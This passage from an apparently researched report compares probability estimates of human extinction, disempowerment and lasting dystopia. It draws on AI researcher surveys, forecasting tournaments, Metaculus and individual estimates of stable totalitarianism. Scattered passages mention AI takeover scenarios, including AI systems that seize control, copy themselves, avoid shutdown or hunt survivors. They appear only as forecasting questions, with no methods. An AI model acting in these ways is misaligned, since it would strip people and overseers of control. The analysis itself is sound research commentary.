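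The results don't support either objection very well. The assumption Dietterich disliked appears only in the question about long-run outcomes, which had the lowest mean, and not in the three about extinction and disempowerment. The version that specified a cause, loss of control, received the highest estimates, which weakens van Erven's complaint. More detail about how AI might kill everyone could easily have raised the estimates further.

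A broader form of the criticism, which is harder to answer, is that asking people for the probability of extinction implies that serious researchers consider it possible. Someone who had never thought about it may then feel that zero would be a foolish answer. AI Impacts points out that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction, but they still had to give a number when asked about it.

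Critics also point out that AI Impacts has received funding from Effective Altruism Funds and other backers of a movement that regards AI as a major threat to humanity. Grace replied that her colleagues hold varied views about the danger and that she had written one of the best accounts of the arguments against it. AI Impacts adds that it has little reason to please anyone because funding has been easy to get, and that it pays much of the money to respondents to attract people who wouldn't otherwise take part. The funding is a reason to read the survey questions carefully, and the researchers have published them.

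### Who replies

Because 85% of those contacted did not answer, the results could mainly reflect the views of worried people. The researchers tried to prevent this by describing the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, so few people can have quit when extinction came up.

The best evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. They are unlikely to have joined the survey out of fear of AI, and their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%.

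This doesn't rule out the opposite bias, in which sceptics like Dietterich stay away. From an informal poll of 12 non-respondents to the 2024 survey, AI Impacts estimated that perhaps 10% decline because of their opinions. If 10% of the non-respondents in 2023 were sceptics who would all have given a probability below 5%, and the rest resembled the people who answered, the median for everyone contacted would be the answer about 45% of the way up the list of actual responses. According to AI Impacts, that answer is still 5%. Sceptics would have to make up a much larger share of non-respondents to change the median substantially.

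Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face raised a different objection: the researchers left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Adding them would change whose opinions the survey measures. Specialists in discrimination or privacy might well give lower probabilities of extinction, but whether they should count as experts on extinction risk can't be decided by any sampling method.

### What worries researchers without a prompt

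A team at University College London asked AI researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", to avoid suggesting any danger. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 3.4% of the answers concerned existential risk, 4.0% alignment and control (whether AI systems will do what people want), and 1.0% disempowerment. The team could put one answer in up to three categories, so these three concerns together account for between 4.0% and 8.4% of answers. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

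The paper appeared in March 2026, but the team collected the answers in June and July 2024. It invited 99,516 authors of AI papers and offered no payment. The stated response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey. The team analysed 4,260 responses, equal to 4.3% of those invited, and 3,718 of these included an answer to the open question.

These results are compatible with those of Grace and colleagues. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is happening already. Grace's respondents showed this pattern. When asked how much concern eleven dangers deserved over the next thirty years, 86% said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other danger on the list. Few of the London team's respondents put extinction first, but the question couldn't detect anyone who ranked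 it second. The title of the team's summary for Responsible AI UK, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*, therefore overstates the finding.

O'Donovan and colleagues criticise Grace's surveys for treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and argue that asking for probabilities hides the variety of opinion in the field. The first criticism is fair, given how inconsistent the researchers' forecasts about tasks and occupations are. The second applies more to the headlines than to the surveys, since Grace and colleagues published the full spread of answers.

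### People who work on AI safety

People who study these risks for a living give much higher estimates. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees: "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. Nine people gave 70% or more. The lowest answer was 5%, which is the typical answer among AI researchers.

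The published results cover only the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, and the organisers gave no response rate. Even a complete set of answers would probably overrepresent people who think the danger is serious, because those who think it is slight are unlikely to spend their careers on it, and organisers are unlikely to invite them. Attendees could also read one another's memos beforehand, so some may have influenced each other.

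Even within the field, survey results depend heavily on who is asked and how the form is laid out. Surveys in 2020 and 2021 asked AI safety researchers about the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI. The 2021 survey had 44 respondents, and their median estimate was 30% for catastrophes in which AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended. The 2020 survey had 75 respondents and a median of only 10%, even though it also covered deliberate misuse, which should have raised the answers. People from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation known for its pessimism about AI, made up 5 of the 27 respondents who named an employer in 2021 and 1 of 43 in 2020. The 2020 survey also offered a list of possible answers, with fourteen below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made a low answer seem more normal.

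Another explanation for low estimates is that most AI researchers don't know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes two camps in Field's results. People who regard AI as a tool they can control give low probabilities, and people who regard it as an agent they can't control give high ones. But Grace's respondents who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median as the rest, when they should have given much lower answers if unfamiliarity were the main reason for low estimates. Respondents who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers, still far below 25%.

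Exposure to the arguments can change people's answers. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people before and after an hour-long event at Harvard in March 2026, where Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They used Grace's question about future AI advances, but told the audience to assume that outside intervention would do little to restrain AI companies. Among the 89 people whose answers were compared, from an audience of about 180, the median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Nine of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs.

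The event changed some minds, but a larger gap existed before Soares began speaking, when the audience's median was about ten times that of Grace's respondents on nearly the same question. Most of that difference probably comes from who chose to attend a talk with that title, along with the added assumption and more than two years of progress in AI.

### Well-known individuals

Newspapers often quote prominent individuals instead of surveys. Such quotes mainly reflect who chose to speak, while a survey at least puts the same question to people whom the speakers didn't select. In September 2026, for example, Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction by AI within a decade above 10%. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* notes that he was giving a personal view, not Anthropic's, and later said that the risk from current models was low. A summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times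 article changed his deadline to "this decade", which leaves about four years instead of ten. Geoffrey Hinton endorsed 10% in the same week, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, so he was probably responding to a number already in the news rather than giving an independent estimate. Eliezer Yudkowsky is one of the most pessimistic people in the debate, but a list of such figures would omit him because he refuses to give a percentage. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that "doom" can mean extinction, existential catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, depending on the speaker. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Humanity's survival until 2036 would not refute Hubinger's estimate,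 which allows up to a 90% chance of it.

### Extinction, disempowerment and misery

The 2008 survey asked about extinction alone, but nearly all the later questions combine it with disempowerment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* nonetheless calls the 14.4% mean from Grace's survey an "extinction risk". AI Impacts says it doesn't know how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction, but sees some evidence that the share is low. Some respondents wrote in other disasters, and AI researchers often seem more concerned about outcomes in which people survive. AI Impacts chose the broad wording to include futures that are effectively the end of humanity even though some people remain alive.

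Respondents also disagree about what disempowerment means. One person at the 2026 summit put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another counted a future as disempowerment only if almost none of humanity's values survive. If both expected people to live well under AI systems, the first could still give a high probability of disempowerment and the second a low one.

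None of these questions is specifically about a future of lasting misery. Some respondents may have counted one under "extremely bad" or "disempowerment", but its share of the total is unknown. A permanent human dictatorship fits these categories even less clearly, because some humans would still be in control. Several participants in 2008 named a totalitarian world government as a risk missing from the form. The organisers of the 2026 summit did not ask how likely people were to use AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state, but 43 of the 59 respondents wanted the field to put more effort into preventing it.

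## Forecasting tournaments and their accuracy so far

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which the political scientist Philip Tetlock helped to found, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 169 people estimated the chances of global disasters, wrote out their reasons and tried to change one another's minds. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons, climate and disease. Survey respondents, by contrast, can give a probability of extinction in a few seconds without having to defend it.

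Superforecasters earned their reputation in an earlier contest, a four-year competition to predict political and economic events that a research agency of the US intelligence services began in 2011. Tetlock and his colleague Barbara Mellers recruited volunteers online, picked out the most accurate 2% and had them work in teams. These teams won easily, even against intelligence analysts, according to *Asking Better Questions* (2023). But Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, has since said that it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the evidence, found it unclear whether skilled generalists do better than specialists. Most of the superforecasters' past forecasts also covered only the next year or two, a much shorter period than the one to 2100.

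### What the tournament asked and found

Superforecasters and specialists first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists, and everyone debated again before giving new forecasts (*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, 2023).

The institute could not easily pay people for accuracy, since nobody can collect a prize after human extinction. For dates after 2030, it therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those who guessed best got the highest scores. In theory, careful people who can't confer will expect one another to end up near the truth, so they have to look for the truth themselves. The institute also offered prizes for good written explanations.

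Reciprocal scoring may also reward people for knowing the other forecasters. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, reports that the best scorers thought extinction less likely. The top fifth of superforecasters gave a median of 0.088% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, against 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave 0.24%, against 3% for all AI experts. Superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known for years. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. High reciprocal scores are therefore a weak reason to prefer the lower estimates.

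This tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The blogger Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that even the Black Death might not have counted as a catastrophe, because the deaths were spread over decades. None of the tournament's questions covered permanent dystopia.

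| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe (4% versus 2.13%), but only a fifth as likely to cause extinction. Alexander suggests this is because an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors.

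The superforecasters' total of 1% is far below Ord's one in six. The gap is proportionally widest for engineered disease, which Ord put at 3.3% and the superforecasters at 0.01%. Ord's figures are higher partly because he also counts a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Participants also had no chance to debate engineered disease, because the institute's funders were afraid of spreading dangerous ideas. The institute asked about it only in a separate survey afterwards.

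The experts were not typical of their fields. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* notes that 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Another commenter notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspects that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, didn't notice anyone in his groups with substantial expertise in machine learning.

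The wording of the questions may also have affected the forecasts. Members of the public gave vastly lower probabilities when they answered in odds instead of percentages, but the institute didn't test this on the tournament's participants. One of its employees expected a smaller effect on people who had thought about the subject before or were used to handling probabilities. That is plausible, but the effect on the public was so large that even a small fraction of it would matter.

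### Why so few people changed their minds

After four months of discussion, superforecasters and experts were about as far apart as when they started. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence methodically, but makes more sense if they were looking to confirm what they already believed and had little fear of soon being proved wrong. In support, Karger and colleagues observe that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried others would be. The first observation is weak evidence of bias, because someone who expects the danger to come only with superhuman AI has no reason to make unusual predictions about the next few years.

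Several participants blamed the format. McCluskey thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions, and would have preferred to concentrate on a few central disagreements about AI. Others, commenting on the institute's announcement, said they had argued with anonymous users in comment threads and waited more than a week for a reply.

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group, this time only on AI risk. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptical of the danger. They recruited the worried participants, all specialists, through the wider effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on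 the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

| Median forecast | Worried group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
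| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The researchers chose these people because they disagreed, so the gap between 20% and 0.12% doesn't measure how divided experts are in general. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so the result counts against the idea that people disagree because they haven't listened. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to the attention AI risk had begun to get from governments and the public after the release of GPT-4, rather than to the discussions.

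The groups also agreed that AI would become very capable this century. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, doubted theoretical arguments with many steps, and wanted evidence of AI systems actually doing dangerous things. The worried group started from the fact that many large mammals died out on most continents when humans arrived. They thought humanity would be in similar trouble once AI was much more capable than people.

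This study defined "existential catastrophe" narrowly, as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy of less than $1 trillion a year. The definition excluded dystopia, so forecasters were not supposed to count a scenario in which AI systems took control, ran a booming economy and kept a few million people alive with no say in their future. One commenter, whose estimates otherwise resembled those of the worried group, thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general.

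The groups' estimates were much closer on the question about the next thousand years, which defined severe harm as extinction, the loss of half the population, or human well-being below 4 out of 10. This question covered a longer period and included milder outcomes, so it is unclear which difference narrowed the gap. Humanity could also recover from losing half its population, so the sceptics' 30% is not an estimate of existential catastrophe. If the yearly risk were constant, that 30% would imply about a 2.7% chance of these harms before 2100, more than 20 times the sceptics' estimate for existential catastrophe in that period. They must therefore have expected most of the harm to come later, or to fall short of extinction and permanent collapse.

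The researchers also asked participants for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find a system with dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, averaged over both possible answers.

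### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, counting each date as a separate question. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the results for AI in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*.

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
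| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| The score it reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score it reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score it reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more so. Superforecasters expected the most expensive training run before the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Alexander noted that a leak had already put the cost of GPT-4 at $63 million by mid-2023.

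Neither the experts nor the superforecasters were more accurate overall. Both were too optimistic about clean technology, the experts more so. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts seem to have expected more from the technologies they study, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on carbon capture. Both groups easily beat educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat a formula that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, which is a reason to prefer a group's median to a famous person's estimate.

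The institute had hoped that accuracy on questions about 2024 would show whose estimates for 2100 to trust. It found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and any view about long-run risk. The participants were so close in accuracy that even a real connection would have been hard to detect, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. Still, the results don't support a claim that the tournament's best forecasters thought extinction either likely or unlikely.

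The errors about AI give superforecasters a reason to raise their estimates, and a later survey suggests by how much. The institute asked 78 of them to assume that by 2070 the world has artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply do any human job. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. For AI experts it rose from 2% to 6%. A superforecaster who once doubted that AGI would come but now expects it should therefore estimate about 1%, still well below the experts. Most of the disagreement was about what AGI would do once it existed, which test scores can't settle. AGI in 2030 might also be more dangerous than AGI in 2069, because people would have less time to prepare, and the survey didn't ask about the two cases separately.

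More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Newer forecasts

The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. But most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the superintelligence that AI company leaders said was imminent.

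In spring 2026 the panel predicted the length of the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI would be able to complete four times out of five by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

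Superforecasters on the panel, who were more doubtful than the experts in 2022, have raised their expectations of AI's effect on society by more than the experts have. Both groups now see an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's latest estimates of catastrophe, from May and June 2026. The threshold is the same as in the tournament, but the experts had to assume either slow progress, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, or rapid progress, in which AI matches the best humans at mental and physical work by then.

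| Chance that AI causes the death of over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Panel experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Panel experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even assuming rapid progress, the 2026 experts gave a lower figure for 2100 than the 2022 experts gave without that assumption. Little that happened in those four years seems reassuring enough to explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that the institute recruited a different mix of people. If so, the choice of experts affects the answer about as much as four years of news.

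The two scenarios can't easily be combined into one overall probability. An early report on the panel gave a 23% probability of rapid progress by 2030. But according to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, titotal pointed out that the question had asked panellists to predict the panel's own later verdict, and the institute corrected its wording.

Anyone can make forecasts on the website Metaculus, where people pose questions and the site combines the answers. About 1,800 people have answered jzima's *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017), and their combined forecast in October 2025 was 1%, the same as the superforecasters' median. Metaculus users are much more pessimistic than the superforecasters about lesser disasters. Tamay's *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018) asks about a fall within any five-year period. Metaculus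 users gave this a 35% chance in August 2025, while the superforecasters gave a similar event 9%. In June 2026 Metaculus showed a 25% chance that such a catastrophe, if it happens, will be due to AI, and a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe would cut the population by at least 95%. Multiplying 35% by 25% gives about a 9% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI, and multiplying that by 30% gives a 2.6% chance of one that cuts the population by at least 95%.

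*Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk* criticizes the site's forecasts for seeming to contradict one another. Some of them are compatible, because a 95% fall in population would still leave about 400 million people alive, and most such disasters might stop short of extinction. Others are harder to reconcile. A page for a question by will_aldred (2024) also lists a 2% forecast that AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100, twice the forecast for extinction from all causes. Both could be right only if a few thousand people survived in at least half of those cases. Different people answered the two questions, and anyone who correctly predicts extinction will not be alive to receive points for it.

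### Whether governments should use these numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider the tournament the best exercise of its kind but think governments shouldn't base policy on its results. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic with past cases, a theory or a good track record, and that forecasters of AI catastrophe have none of these.

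Insurers can price a driver's risk because they have records of thousands of similar drivers. For AI, people have tried comparisons with extinct animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Scientists can estimate the danger from asteroids without having seen a large impact, because physics connects the size of asteroids to how often they strike and how much damage they do. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the tournament's written explanations, they found the kind of speculation that anyone might offer, such as that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and wipe out humanity by accident.

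Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a track record can't show who is good at estimating very small risks. Suppose two forecasters always know the true probability of an event, but the second never gives a figure below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. They calculate that it would take around 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score higher under the logarithmic score, a common scoring rule.

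The number is so large because the two forecasters in the example answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. About 100,000 questions would be enough if both forecasters answered the same ones, and about 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. Researchers could run a test of 1,000 questions, so they could in principle detect a habit of exaggerating small risks. But the test would have to use events that happen occasionally, and someone who forecast those well might still be wrong about AI.

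Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that the logarithmic score gives an unlimited penalty to a forecast of zero if the event happens, which encourages people to err upwards. This matters little for the tournament, which used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions. They also say that anyone who uses the numbers should prefer the superforecasters' estimates to the experts', because trained forecasters usually do better. The accuracy check doesn't support this, since the two groups were equally accurate overall and the experts did better on AI.

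They would rather have forecasters predict milestones on which they can demonstrate skill, such as the effect of AI on jobs. They think governments should choose policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development because they expect such restrictions to increase existential risk.

A reader soundly objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that governments should also ask whether their policies would be good enough if the risk is high. Defenders of forecasting add that numbers make it easier to see how much two people disagree and what evidence would change their minds.

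For some decisions the disagreement hardly matters. When superforecasters and experts in the tournament's surveys divided an extra $10,000 among the dangers, both groups gave AI the largest share, although their estimates of extinction by AI differed about eightfold. One sceptic in the 2023 project thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying the same way as to a 25% chance. But a policy as drastic as halting AI development might be worthwhile at 20% and not at 0.12%, and no forecasting record yet shows which figure is closer to the truth.

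Another reader of the essay argued that even with better forecasts of the total risk, a government choosing a policy would still need to know how much the policy would change that risk. The panel estimated the risk at 2% with slow AI progress and 10% with rapid progress, but a government that forced developers to slow down would not necessarily get the same reduction. The experts were comparing two possible worlds, and progress might be slow in one of them because AI turned out to be hard to build.

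## Published figures for lasting dystopia and mass suffering

Organisers of surveys and tournaments have rarely asked about lasting misery, apart from one question in which low human well-being counted as a severe harm. The few published figures for lasting dystopia and mass suffering therefore come from individuals, who mostly present them as guesses.

### A world totalitarian government

The economist Bryan Caplan published the best-known figure in his 2008 book chapter "The Totalitarian Threat". He gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. He repeated the passage in a 2008 Econlib blog post, and 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* also quotes the conditional probabilities he gave with it.

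| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and people keep their reproductive freedom | 3% |
| The same screening exists, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

Much of the jump from 0.1% to 25% follows from the definition, so the jump alone doesn't show how dangerous political unity is. A world government can hardly exist alongside some 200 independent countries unless nearly all of them are totalitarian and act together. If only one country is left, a world government already exists, and it only has to turn totalitarian and last. Caplan's substantive claim is that such a government has a one in four chance of doing so.

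He thinks such a government could last because it would have no neighbours. In a 2005 Econlib preview of the chapter, he argued that totalitarian regimes need committed successors, and that contact with freer countries demoralises the candidates. After Mao died, for example, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to fairly normal lives. North Korea is a counterexample so far, since the Kim family has handed down power twice even though the country borders a rich democracy.

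Caplan's figures also imply that he puts the chance of a single world state at no more than 20%. With a higher chance, his 25% risk of lasting totalitarianism under such a state would alone take the total above 5%. A reader who accepts the 25% but thinks the world has an even chance of uniting within a thousand years should put the total at 12.5% or more. Caplan warned that people who want a world government to manage catastrophic risks could be helping to bring about totalitarianism.

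Caplan's 5% covers ten centuries, so it looks larger than it is beside the other estimates for this century. At a constant rate, it is about 0.5% per century. An earlier version of 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* described it as a 5% risk of "perpetual totalitarianism", then called the true risk much lower because most long-lasting regimes would eventually end. But Caplan's estimate required a regime to last only a thousand years, so the disagreement was partly about the definition.

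### A calculation that changed a hundredfold

In August 2024 Stephen Clare, who had earlier estimated the risk of an extinction-level war, wrote an article for 80,000 Hours on "stable totalitarianism", meaning a totalitarian regime that lasts for many millennia or for ever. He put the chance at "much less than 1%" in the 80,000 Hours newsletter announcing the article, *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024). The article multiplied the probabilities of three steps to get about 1 in 33,000, which Clare rounded to 1 in 30,000.

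Several readers thought this figure was far too low. When 80,000 Hours posted the article on an online forum as *Stable totalitarianism*, it said it had already made changes in response to feedback. The current calculation gives about 1 in 330.

| Original step | Probability | Revised step | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone eventually invents an AI system that gives its controller a decisive edge over rivals | 10% | Technology, particularly AI, makes it possible to entrench a regime | 25% |
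| A totalitarian state invents it first, or the first state to invent it turns totalitarian | 3% | A leader or group tries to use the technology for this | 25% |
| The state uses AI to make its rule permanent | 1% | They gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and entrench their rule | 5% |
| **All three** | **0.003%** | **All three** | **0.3%** |

The three probabilities rose by factors of 2.5, 8.3 and 5, so their product rose by a factor of about 104. None of these increases is very large for a subject with no data. If each of three estimates could be wrong by a factor of five, their product could be wrong by a factor of 125.

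The steps also changed. One reader had asked whether a regime needs a decisive edge from the start, whether it could begin as a democracy or even a company, and why the chance of permanent rule was only 1%. Of the original steps, the second had the lowest probability relative to its replacement. It required a totalitarian state to win a race to invent the technology. In the revised version, any leader or group can try, and Clare notes that a government could buy, copy or steal the technology after someone else invents it. The original calculation therefore left out several routes to the same outcome, which is a common reason estimates built from steps come out low.

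The revised steps are better for this reason, but their numbers are no better supported. The original version gave a 0.3% chance, with no deadline, that a totalitarian regime would gain unprecedented power at all. The revised version gives the same 0.3% chance, over roughly the next century, that a regime will gain such power and keep it. The estimated chance of a regime gaining and keeping such power therefore rose, even though the period became shorter.

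Clare invites readers to substitute their own numbers. A reader who is now sure that AI will make entrenchment possible, and who keeps his probabilities for the other two steps, gets 1.25%, while one who gives all three steps an even chance gets 12.5%. Clare says his figure is low partly because he expects the rest of the world to resist, so, like Ord's one in six, it includes a forecast of how hard people will try to prevent the catastrophe.

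The choice between 1 in 33,000 and 1 in 330 seems to have had little effect on the advice. 80,000 Hours rated work on the problem "sometimes recommended" before it published any calculation, and it gives the same rating alongside the revised calculation.

Once Caplan's figure is converted to a century, it is less than twice Clare's revised figure. This similarity is weak support for either, because Clare knew Caplan's estimate and cites it, and because the two describe different outcomes. Caplan's estimate is for a regime that rules the world, though it may fall after a thousand years. Clare's is for a regime that lasts indefinitely, and it may not need to rule everyone, since one of the scenarios he lists is a government that entrenches itself in a single large country. But his last step requires a decisive advantage over rivals, which such a government might not have, so it is unclear whether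 the 0.3% includes this scenario.

### Regimes that control part of the future

David Althaus, who studies long-term risks from cruel or fanatical leaders, thought this omission mattered a great deal. Replying to the original estimate of 1 in 30,000, he agreed that a totalitarian regime is very unlikely to control all or even most of humanity's future. But he thought a totalitarian or fanatical regime was considerably more likely, "perhaps even more than 1%", to control a substantial part of that future and cause astronomical suffering indefinitely. He added that he had not thought about the question much.

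Clare argued that other countries would have strong reasons to oppose a totalitarian superpower. Althaus replied that autocracies often help one another, as Germany, Italy and Japan did before and during the Second World War. He estimated that autocracies produce perhaps 20–25% of the world's economic output today. If they kept that share and never reformed, a coalition of them might control a similar share of the future.

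That argument is about how much such regimes might control, and it would take a further argument to show that they would cause suffering on a vast scale. Althaus thinks that most people in China, leaving aside groups such as political prisoners and the Uyghurs, are probably doing fairly well. His main worry is about fanatics who believe that their enemies deserve to suffer. In a pilot survey, he found that 22% of religious participants at least tentatively agreed that if hell didn't exist, people should create it to punish sinners. This result makes it harder to assume that nobody with power would want mass suffering, although agreeing with a survey statement doesn't commit anyone to acting on it, and most people who hold such views will never govern a country.

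Althaus's 1% includes regimes that don't dominate the world, which Clare's figures exclude, but only if they cause astronomical suffering. Clare would count a stable, world-dominating dictatorship that kept its subjects in moderate discomfort, but Althaus would not. His 1% therefore doesn't directly contradict either of Clare's figures.

### The dystopias in Ord's table

Ord's table has no row for dystopia, but its figures limit how likely he could think one is. Dystopias that AI doesn't cause belong mainly to his group of "other" human-made risks, which he puts at 1 in 50, so their probability can't be much above 2%. An unknown part of his 10% for AI may consist of futures in which people survive without any prospect of a good life. The total could be close to zero if none of the AI risk is of this kind, and would be about 12% if dystopias made up all of the AI risk and the whole "other"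 group.

Any estimate within that range requires a guess. For example, if dystopias account for a fifth of the "other" group and a tenth of the AI risk, the total would be about 1.4%, more than four times Clare's revised figure. Ord has not published anything that shows whether he would accept those shares.

Ord's test for permanence is also looser than Clare's. In a passage that the earlier version of the 80,000 Hours article quotes, he says a dystopia can be an existential catastrophe even if it doesn't last millions of years and isn't impossible to escape. It qualifies if, once it ends, humanity is much more likely to collapse or die out than to recover its prospects. A thousand-year regime like Caplan's would count if it left the survivors with no realistic hope of a good future, but would be only a dark age if they could start again.

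He also counts dystopias that the people living in them want, so even a published figure for dystopia would be too high an estimate of the chance of lasting misery.

According to Aird's database, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong did not estimate the chance that bad global governance would lead to extinction or permanent collapse, because they thought nobody could quantify it. Their definition excluded dystopia, so even an estimate would have missed most of what worries Caplan and Clare.

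### Seizures of power with AI

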